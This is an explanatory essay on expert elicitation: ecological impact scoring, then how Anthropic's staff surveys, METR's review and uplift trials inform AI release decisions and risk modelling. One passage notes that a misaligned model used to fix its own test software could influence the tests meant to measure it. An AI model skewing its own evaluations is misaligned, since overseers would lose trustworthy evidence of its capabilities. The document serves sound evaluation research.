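Across these studies, experts were better at ranking things than at estimating their size. The ornithologists could tell more common species from rarer ones, but their estimates of how many to expect differed threefold. In Spencer Gulf, the ranking of the ecosystems was fairly stable, while their scores changed a lot. These results support using expert scores to decide where to look first, but they also make it risky to tie a fixed action to a particular score. The seagrass survey suggests that a stable ranking can still be wrong.

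Experts also seem to give too much weight to what they often see. This probably explains the galah result, and it may affect marine scores. Scientists have watched coral and seagrass for decades, but few have seen a deep sponge garden before and after trawling. If they base their scores on the harms they know best, they will underrate pressures on habitats they rarely see. No one has yet shown this for impact maps, because testing it would require field data from those habitats.

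As in the Great Barrier Reef forecasts, pooling the experts' estimates reduced the errors that differed between experts but not the ones they shared. One ornithologist's figure of 45 species and another's of 15 partly offset each other, but the average still had too few thornbills.

Experts did rather better in New South Wales, where conservation staff had used structured elicitation to draw up plans for six threatened species. Each plan included a prediction of how the species would respond to management. Five years later, experts compared the predictions with monitoring data, and three of the six matched closely. Six cases are too few to establish a success rate. But because the predictions used indicators that people would keep measuring, the experts could find out where they had been wrong and revise the plans, which few users of an impact map can do.

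### How governments use the scores now

Governments still use impact scores despite the results of field tests, partly because nothing else covers a whole coastline. The UN World Ocean Assessment's *Cumulative effects* describes how South Africa combined maps of 31 pressures with expert impact scores to map ecosystem condition in four categories of degradation. Such maps inform policy and help planners decide where to expand marine protected areas. To guide conservation and restoration in the United States, Magel et al. (2025) used a free habitat-risk program to assess the risk to eelgrass and kelp from 17 current and future threats.

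Readers can easily trust a map of this kind more than its evidence supports. South Africa's map uses pressures as a substitute for measured degradation, so it would closely match a map of pressures if a later study compared the two. A reader who sees only the word "condition" in the title might take that match as confirmation that the map is accurate. Most of the indicators behind the Baltic biodiversity grades, by contrast, come from observations of the sea.

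Some official assessments show how uncertain their judgements are. Australia's national marine grades have confidence labels, and an assessment of three cave amphipods for the US government included the experts' full probability curves. Jones and colleagues reported in 2018 that the common methods for mapping impacts did not include any measure of the experts' uncertainty. An agency could add one by marking the map cells whose category changes between the best-case and worst-case weights.

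The agency could also test the map before relying on it, for much less than the cost of surveying the whole coast. It would choose sites at random from cells with low, middle and high scores, including some where the habitat is expected but may have disappeared. Surveyors who don't know the scores would measure the condition of each site, using indicators that are not part of the pressure data. About 29 independent sites would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between score and condition, and about 85 would give the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. A second visit some years later would show whether high-scoring sites are getting worse faster than the others.

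Agencies can also test the experts who supply the weights. In *Evaluating the accuracy and calibration of expert predictions under uncertainty*, McBride, Fidler and Burgman (2012) asked ecologists to predict the results of studies that journals had accepted but not yet published. An agency could likewise draw seed questions for its next set of weights from forthcoming studies of how trawling or run-off affects local habitats.

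## AI release decisions that rest on staff surveys and expert ratings

AI developers can test many of a model's abilities before release, but once a model does well on every test, they have to rely more on human judgement. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, has increasingly relied on such judgement to assess whether its models can carry out AI research without human help. It has published enough for outsiders to criticise its method in detail.

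### How a release decision works

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one requires. It groups the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as the number rises. In 2025, the next threshold for AI research, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company worried that such models could speed up AI progress so much that nobody could assess the risks in time. For a model above the threshold, it promised to protect the weights against theft and to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals.

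Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes how the company chooses the model's safety level. A testing team examines several versions of the model, including some without safety training, and uses the highest score any of them reaches. An internal review team then critiques the testers' report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

Many of the tests are rule-out tests, which any model above the threshold should pass. Suppose staff think there is a 10% chance that a model is above the threshold. A model above it would pass a certain test 98% of the time, and a model below it 20% of the time. If the model fails, Bayes' rule lowers the probability from 10% to about 0.3%. But models below the threshold also improve. Once they pass the test 95% of the time, a pass leaves the probability at about 10%. The test is then saturated, and the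 company has lost its best evidence that the model is safe, although a pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

### How the survey replaced the tests

When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, the company's tests were still informative. The model scored 0.355 on a set of small research projects, where a score below 0.6 ruled out that it had reached the threshold. In another test, it had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It passed 9% of the harder checks, below the limit of 90%.

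Anthropic also asked a few researchers to spend over two hours trying Opus 4 on their own work. They estimated how much more productive it made them and said whether it could completely automate a junior researcher's job. All four who answered said no. Under Anthropic's rule, the survey counted as evidence that the model was below the threshold if fewer than half the participants said yes and the median estimate of productivity was below three times the normal level. This rule is lenient, because eight people in a survey of 18 could say yes and the company could still rule out the threshold.

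By November 2025, Opus 4.5 had scored 0.604 on the research projects, just over the limit, and passed most of the other tests. Anthropic therefore added a survey of 18 staff to its main evidence in the model's *System Card* (2025). It recruited most of them from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. None thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two described it, with significant caveats, as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher.

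The 18 respondents' median estimate was that Opus 4.5 had doubled their productivity, which was within the limit of three times. The mean was 3.2 times, a gain of 220%, and would have exceeded the limit if Anthropic's rule had used it. The median is a reasonable choice because a few wild guesses can distort a mean, but it also hides any large gains that a few people may really have had.

For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its finding was "primarily informed" by impressions of the model and a survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them thought the model could fully automate an entry-level job with current or near-future scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), but some thought it could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. The latter view was a reason for caution because experimental scaffolding had more than doubled the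 model's performance on one test.

| Model | Staff surveyed | Main basis for the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 4 | Tests mostly well below their limits, supported by the survey |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | Tests at about their limits, the survey and staff impressions |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | The survey and staff impressions |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | None cited | Daily use, a capability index and measures of research speed |

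Anthropic had changed the threshold by the time it released Opus 5. A model now crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the company looked for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress and did not find one. Anthropic no longer relied on the old tests because the model had beaten the best human results on all but two of them.

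Anthropic's most important evidence was that staff had used Opus 5 extensively in their own work and that the model did not seem close to replacing them. This is still expert judgement, but it is harder to check than the survey because there is no count of answers. Anthropic also used an index that combines many benchmark results, and internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. It publishes little about those internal measures, for competitive reasons.

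Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report again found that the company's research was significantly faster but not twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a measure of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers. On this measure, an earlier model, Mythos 5, scored 50.3% and an unreleased model scored 62.8%. Such scores can show movement towards a threshold that a survey would miss if everyone kept answering no.

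In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Models can apply one rule to far more work than 16 people could read, but they may give too much credit to work by similar models. A constant error cannot explain the rise, because if the raters had always credited Claude with a fixed share of the work that people led, that share must have been below 1% in February. But an error that grew as people and models worked more closely together could explain it. Anthropic could check for this by asking people to rate a random sample of the work without seeing the models' ratings.

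### METR's review of the February 2026 survey

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). In that part, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level AI researcher. The company treated AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other fields, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. Because most of the tests were saturated, the claim about entry-level work depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

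METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the most important question in Anthropic's survey, which was whether the model could take over an entry-level job within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at one in a thousand had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

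Five of the 16 participants did not initially put the chance below 50%. Anthropic sent those five direct messages to clarify what they meant, but did not message the other 11. Four of the five then put the chance below 50%, and the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in the Risk Report that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a no. It would have been accurate to say that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly.

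The wording also favoured a low rating. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told participants at the top of the form that it was a main input to ruling ASL-4 in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees could easily tell which answer the company expected.

METR considered the survey's framing, the follow-up messages and the small sample minor issues. It was more concerned about the coarse answer options and whether the staff were well calibrated. Its own randomised trial of AI's effect on software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. METR especially doubted that staff could judge what a model they had hardly used might do with better scaffolding.

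It also found two gaps in the argument. First, Anthropic had not shown that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. Second, a model could greatly speed up AI progress without replacing researchers completely, for example if it did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. The threshold Anthropic applied to Opus 5 covers this second case, because a dramatic acceleration is enough to cross it.

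METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the Risk Report alone (METR 2026, summary of the original review). It relied on its own measurements of the model's abilities and on months of public use with no credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. This public record is fairly good evidence, since automating a whole field would be hard to hide. But it only became available after the release, so it could not have supported the decision in February.

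### What the 16 answers can support

If all 16 participants had privately put the chance that the model met the threshold at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it did. The survey therefore cannot distinguish a very low risk from one most people would find alarming.

The first answers suggest more doubt than the final count. If the five people who gave a different answer meant a chance of at least 50%, the 16 first answers averaged at least about 16%, even if the other 11 people put the chance at zero. An average that high would be hard to describe as very low, unless the five had misunderstood the question.

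Anthropic says the five respondents who gave high answers had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or thought less of the model's abilities on reflection. It had also mentioned the five answers in the system card. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. Clearing up misunderstandings is part of good elicitation, but Anthropic looked for them only among the high answers. If two people had mistakenly ticked "below 50%" and two others had mistakenly ticked a higher option, the follow-up would have corrected only the second pair, making the model look less capable than the staff believed.

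Anthropic also gave METR unpublished evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this useful but still needed evidence from outside the company. It expected Anthropic to revise the Risk Report to state that a participant had never directly answered the question and that the question covered only "modest" improvements to scaffolding. METR wrote a second version of its review on that assumption, dropping its objections on those two points but keeping its criticism of the survey.

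### A better staff survey

Anthropic could fix most of these faults with ordinary elicitation practice.

| February 2026 survey | Better practice |
|---|---|
| The lowest option was "below 50%" | Ask for a lowest, highest and best probability, with any value from 0% to 100% allowed |
| The title and table heading suggested the expected answer | Use neutral wording, and ask an outsider to guess what the organisers hope to hear |
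| Staff followed up only the five high answers | Show everyone the anonymous answers, discuss the highest and the lowest, then collect private second answers |
| Anthropic published a count after the follow-up | Publish both rounds, including missing answers |
| Readers did not know how much participants had used the model | State how long each person used it, for what work and with which tools |

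The question also needs an answer that someone can check. Anthropic could ask, "Of the next 20 projects we would give entry-level researchers, how many could this model finish to the standard their managers require, with only the help a new employee gets?" Managers could then give the model some of those projects and compare the results with the predictions. A further question could ask how likely the model is to finish at least 18 of the 20 after one month of engineering work on its tools, which is clearer than asking about "modest" work.

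METR recommended a larger sample. Averages improve little beyond about 12 experts, but a larger group is more likely to include people with rare experiences. If one employee in ten has seen the model do something remarkable, a random group of 16 has a 19% chance of including none of them, compared with about 1.5% for a group of 40. Anthropic can recruit on this scale, since it surveyed 132 of its engineers for a separate study of how AI was changing work, as Shibu (2025) reported in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. Some participants should come from outside the company, because employees may share its assumptions and may benefit from a release.

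Seed questions are easier to find here than for most rare harms. Before the testing team runs a new set of tasks, participants could predict how many the model will complete, and the organisers could score the predictions within days. Accurate predictions about short tasks would be weaker evidence of good judgement about work that takes months, so these scores should be only one factor in each participant's weight.

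Anthropic should also choose the probability that triggers stronger safeguards before it sees the answers. If the safeguards cost 2% of the loss they would prevent, the trigger would be 2%, and an answer of "below 50%" would not show whether the probability was above or below that. A full elicitation takes several weeks, which is hard to fit in shortly before a release, but the organisers could hold the first round on an earlier version of the model and the second on the final one.

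### "Low" and "very low"

Anthropic usually states its overall findings in words. For Opus 5, in July 2026, it rated the risk of serious harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Readers could tell that the risk had risen within the same level, but not whether it had risen by a tenth or tenfold.

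Three weeks later, in the August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) links the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's detailed claims still supported "very low", and the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Incidents can raise the best estimate of a risk, while greater uncertainty widens the range around it. If Anthropic had published a best estimate and a credible interval, readers could have seen which had changed.

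A rating can also stay the same while the evidence for it gets weaker, so comparing ratings alone can miss the change. Anthropic kept its rating of automated research at "low" in August, but with noticeably less confidence because its best tests had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Staff may reasonably feel unable to defend a figure such as 0.3% for something that has never happened, and newspapers might quote it as a measurement. Numerical bands would avoid most of this problem. For example, Anthropic could define "very low" as a chance below 0.1% a year and "low" as 0.1% to 1%. Bands would also make weak support easier to see, since 16 answers of "below 50%" don't show that the chance is below 0.1%.

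### Acting as if the model had crossed the threshold

A developer that cannot rule out that a model has crossed a risk threshold can still apply the stronger safeguards. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out. It released the less capable Sonnet 4 at the same time and kept it at ASL-2, because it could rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

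Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were below AI R&D-4, its threshold for automated research. As a precaution, it still promised to write a report on sabotage risk, which the threshold would have required, for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 also already had the security measures that the threshold required. A wrong answer from the 16 staff would therefore have changed the safeguards very little, which partly answers METR's criticism, but it would still have misled readers about the model's capabilities.

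OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took a similar approach to the risk of cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", a level in its safety framework. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI classified the model as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

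If OpenAI had waited for a firm classification, weaker controls would have stayed in place for another 25 days. The release went ahead, but the classification made the safeguards the main issue. This is an advantage because testers can measure the safeguards by trying to get around a model's refusals and counting how often they succeed.

Precaution has drawbacks too. Filters block some legitimate work by biologists and security researchers, and a company that treats every model as dangerous has less reason to find out which ones are. Precaution also depends on having stronger safeguards ready. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it expected to need much stronger safeguards for AI R&D-5, the next threshold for automated research, but had not worked them out in detail. If a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached such a threshold, the cautious choice may be to delay the release.

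### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic lists it among the rules its compliance framework covers. For the most capable models, developers who sign the code agree to assess each serious risk by gathering general information, which can include expert interviews and panels, and by testing the model with methods that are at least state of the art. They also agree to work out how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring the model after release.

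The code lets developers express the estimate as a number, a risk matrix or a word such as "moderate". A staff survey can contribute to the estimate but does not replace testing, so a developer whose tests are saturated would need harder ones, or a good explanation of why its other evidence is enough. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, for example when a model is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe enough. Developers must leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment when they set the risk levels they will accept.

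### Should developers rate their own models?

Developers have the best access to the evidence. Their staff can use a model for weeks before release, study versions without safety training and compare its work with their colleagues' work. They also get quick feedback on everyday research tasks, which is one of the conditions for trustworthy intuition. An outside panel would need months to gain the same experience, and METR depended on documents that Anthropic chose to share.

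Anthropic has also published findings that made it look bad. Its August report disclosed that a safety filter had a gap that the company failed to notice for 11 months. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the Risk Reports, but came to think they contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he criticised Anthropic for relying on "vibes" and a staff survey, but thought every other company's system was worse. He agreed with the release, but wrote in the next part of his commentary that the process was "breaking down".

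The case against self-rating is that one organisation controls every step and benefits from the release. Anthropic chose the participants, wrote the questions, decided whom to contact again and summarised the answers. It can also change the threshold. In 2026 it reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from models that could "significantly help" attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The new wording may be clearer, but it leaves out models that greatly help attackers without replacing an expert.

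The evaluation can depend on the model under review. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it, but considered the risk small because it had found no sign that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals.

An outside review helps only if the reviewer is free to publish it. The pilot agreement allowed Anthropic to veto publication of METR's review, but Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing from the text. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive information but not block publication. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

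The developer's employees could still answer the questions, because they know the model best. An outside organisation would write the survey, be responsible for the agreed trigger, collect the answers and publish them after removing anything dangerous. This arrangement would cost little compared with training a model. It would not correct mistakes that all the employees share, so the outside organisation would also need to run its own tests on the model.

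## AI release decisions where direct tests exist

Experiments can answer some of the questions that AI developers put to their staff. Researchers give an AI model to one group of people, withhold it from a similar group, and compare how well each group does at a task. The difference is called the model's uplift. In two such trials, researchers also asked experts to forecast the result, so their forecasts can be compared with the measured uplift.

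### Developers who thought AI made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used a code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models built in.

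The developers estimated beforehand how long each task would take with and without AI. After the trial, they estimated how much AI had helped. Becker and colleagues also gave economists and machine-learning experts a detailed description of the trial and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts.

| Source of the estimate | Time with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | 61 minutes |
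| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 62 minutes |
| The developers, before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| The developers, after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

All the groups expected AI to save time, but it made the developers slower. METR (2026) later reported a 95% confidence interval of 102 to 139 minutes, which only just excludes no effect.

The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and using it for the trial hardly changed their minds. This is understandable because a developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Without that feedback, even daily use of a tool may not teach people how much it helps.

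Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result widely. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. AI might well speed up people who work on unfamiliar code or use later tools. The developers also knew when they were using AI and reported their own times. Still, the trial is a good reason to distrust staff surveys about productivity, and it contributed to METR's doubts about Anthropic's survey.

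### When people won't work without AI

Because AI tools were improving quickly, METR started a second trial in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

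METR calls these results unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users did not take part. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

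A trial underestimates the time AI saves if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI then saves two hours in ten, or 20%. If the developer holds back two of the four, the measured saving falls to one hour in eight, or 12.5%. If the developer holds back all four, it falls to zero. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it applies only to tasks that enter the trial.

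METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same tasks. It still uses questionnaires. In a May survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the value of their work.

One could try to correct such answers using the first trial. Developers in that trial thought a task that takes 100 minutes without AI took 80 minutes with it, when it actually took 119, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents made the same error, they were working about twice as fast with AI as without it. But people may have become better or worse at judging how AI affects their speed since early 2025, and only another trial could show which.

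### What experts expected of AI in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a much more serious harm, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* states that the forecasts were for 2028 and describes the study as the largest yet of expert views on how AI might enable the use of biological weapons.

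This kind of forecast is useful for release decisions because developers can test whether its condition is true. If it is, the relevant figure is 1.5%. A safeguard that removed the whole 1.2-percentage-point increase would then be worthwhile if it cost less per year than 1.2% of the cost of such an epidemic.

Tests were already finding something close to one of the abilities that the study treated as hypothetical. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026). This does not prove that o3 met the panel's condition, because a top team should do better than most individuals, but it does suggest that a model could meet it well before 2028. Once one does, the 0.3% figure will be out of date, because it assumes that no model has the ability.

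Tests can show whether experts were right about a model's abilities, but probably not whether they were right about the yearly risk of an epidemic. If that risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%, so ten years without an epidemic would hardly help to show which estimate is right.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model can answer questions about laboratory work without being much help to a beginner at the bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested how much models help beginners. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, organised the eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

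The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

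The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Their forecasts implied that about 21 people in the AI group would succeed, but only four did.

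AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew human cells and kept them alive, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also completed this task about six days earlier. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and for 21 of them, more participants in the AI group reached the step.

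Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

During the trial, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source. Many of the skills were easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

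### What the trial can and cannot rule out

On the three core tasks, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. (The upper limit happens to be the same as in the pooled analysis.) AI could therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The forecasters expected AI to raise it by a factor of 2.25, which is inside the interval. They clearly expected too many people to succeed with AI, but they may have been right about the ratio between the groups.

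Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The rates they found were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A finding of "no significant difference" from this trial is therefore weak reassurance.

The pooled estimate is more informative about large effects. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures well, there is about an 85% chance that AI helped at all. There is about a one in eight chance that it more than doubled success on a typical task, and a tenfold gain is extremely unlikely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* expresses only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems fair.

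These conclusions apply to the people and tasks in the trial. A real project would be harder in some ways, because the participants received a fully equipped laboratory and did each task separately. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and become more skilled at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although judging how cells look was part of the work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

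The trial is also weaker evidence about later models. Participants had systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Newer models probably help novices at least as much, so the low end of the interval may still hold for them. But a developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs the high end, 2.62, and a more capable model could exceed it. That limit therefore becomes less useful with each new generation of models.

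*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems that required no laboratory work. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy on these problems is not directly comparable with completing a laboratory task, and a developer who had only the computer-based result could easily overestimate how much the same help would achieve in a laboratory.

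### From a test score to the chance of harm

Even a perfect trial would measure only what people can do with a model. The risk of harm also depends on how many people try to cause it, whether the model's safeguards stop them, and how well their targets are protected. A developer therefore still needs someone to judge how much real-world risk a test result implies.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried to make that judgement explicit for cyberattacks. They used Cybench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) with 40 security puzzles. Each puzzle's difficulty rating is based on how long the fastest human team took to solve it. They chose five puzzles, with solve times from seven minutes to five and a half hours.

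The experts considered a criminal group making harmful software, one step in its attack on a large company. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of succeeding at that step if the puzzle were the hardest one its AI model could solve. They were told that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from forecasters in another study. Following the IDEA protocol, the experts answered privately, held a discussion, and then answered privately again.

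The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of that time and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. A developer could use such estimates to convert a new model's score into a probability without reconvening the panel.

However, the estimates come from very few people. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. They then excluded two who had misunderstood it. The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle, including the discussion. They worked in two groups, whose answers were far apart on the harder puzzles. For one that took the fastest human team about four hours, the remaining five experts answered as follows:

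| | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

The discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but moved the two groups further apart, widening the gap between their averages from about 18 percentage points to 25. The average of all five second answers is 48%, which is not close to any of them. Each group had settled on one line of reasoning, so the table is better read as two opinions than as five.

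Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them greatly. Group B thought that real attacks involve many connected problems, and that solving isolated puzzles would add little. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that adding more puzzles to the benchmark would not settle this disagreement. A controlled trial in which people did work closer to the real step, with and without AI, would provide much better evidence.

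The order of the questions may also have raised the later estimates. The puzzles became steadily harder, and some participants felt inclined to increase their estimate each time. The organisers could check for this by varying the order between experts.

The figures also apply only if the criminals have full use of the model. Suppose safeguards stop nine in ten groups from using it, so that those nine still have the original 25% chance of success, while the tenth has a 65% chance. The average is then 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 65% = 29%. A release decision may therefore depend as much on tests of the safeguards as on tests of the model's abilities.

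### Estimating the whole attack

The chance of success at one step still does not measure harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues extend the approach to a whole attack. They first choose scenarios and divide each into quantities they can estimate. They then estimate what each quantity would be without AI, choose relevant benchmarks, ask experts how AI would change the quantities, and combine the answers.

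Suppose 20 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, and an attack has three steps with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.05, so on average five of the 100 attacks succeed. If each successful attack costs its victim $2 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year.

| Effect of AI | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected loss per year |
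|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.05 | $10 million |
| Raises the second step to 0.35 | 100 | 0.07 | $14 million |
| Also doubles the number of attempts | 200 | 0.07 | $28 million |

In this example, the extra attempts add more to the loss than the extra skill does. A benchmark of difficult puzzles measures skill but provides little information about how many attacks people will attempt, so a developer could watch the score closely and still miss the larger effect.

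The experts answer the IDEA protocol's four-step question, which improves on the earlier study's request for a single probability. A computer then draws thousands of possible values from the experts' ranges, in sets that each come from one expert, and calculates the loss for each set. Drawing each set from one expert keeps disagreements between experts in the result instead of averaging them.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and three errors, and a small error would be harder to notice than an invented one.

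The main practical problem is that one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know enough about both AI and the type of attack. Murray and colleagues also concede that their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few rare attacks could cause most of the damage.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such methods. One unsolved problem is that most risk models treat the uncertainties about different steps of an attack as unrelated, although an AI model that helps with one step will probably help with others. Suppose each of three steps has a 0.3 chance of success if AI is useless to attackers and 0.6 if it is useful, and the two cases are equally likely. Using the average of 0.45 for each step gives a 0.091 chance that all three succeed. But if AI is useful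 for either all three steps or none, the chance is the average of 0.3³ and 0.6³, or about 0.12, which is a third higher.

Researchers also can't easily check the final estimate, because the worst events have not happened and records of smaller incidents often don't show whether AI played a part. Attacks carried out without AI will become harder to find for comparison, much as METR struggled to find developers willing to work without it.

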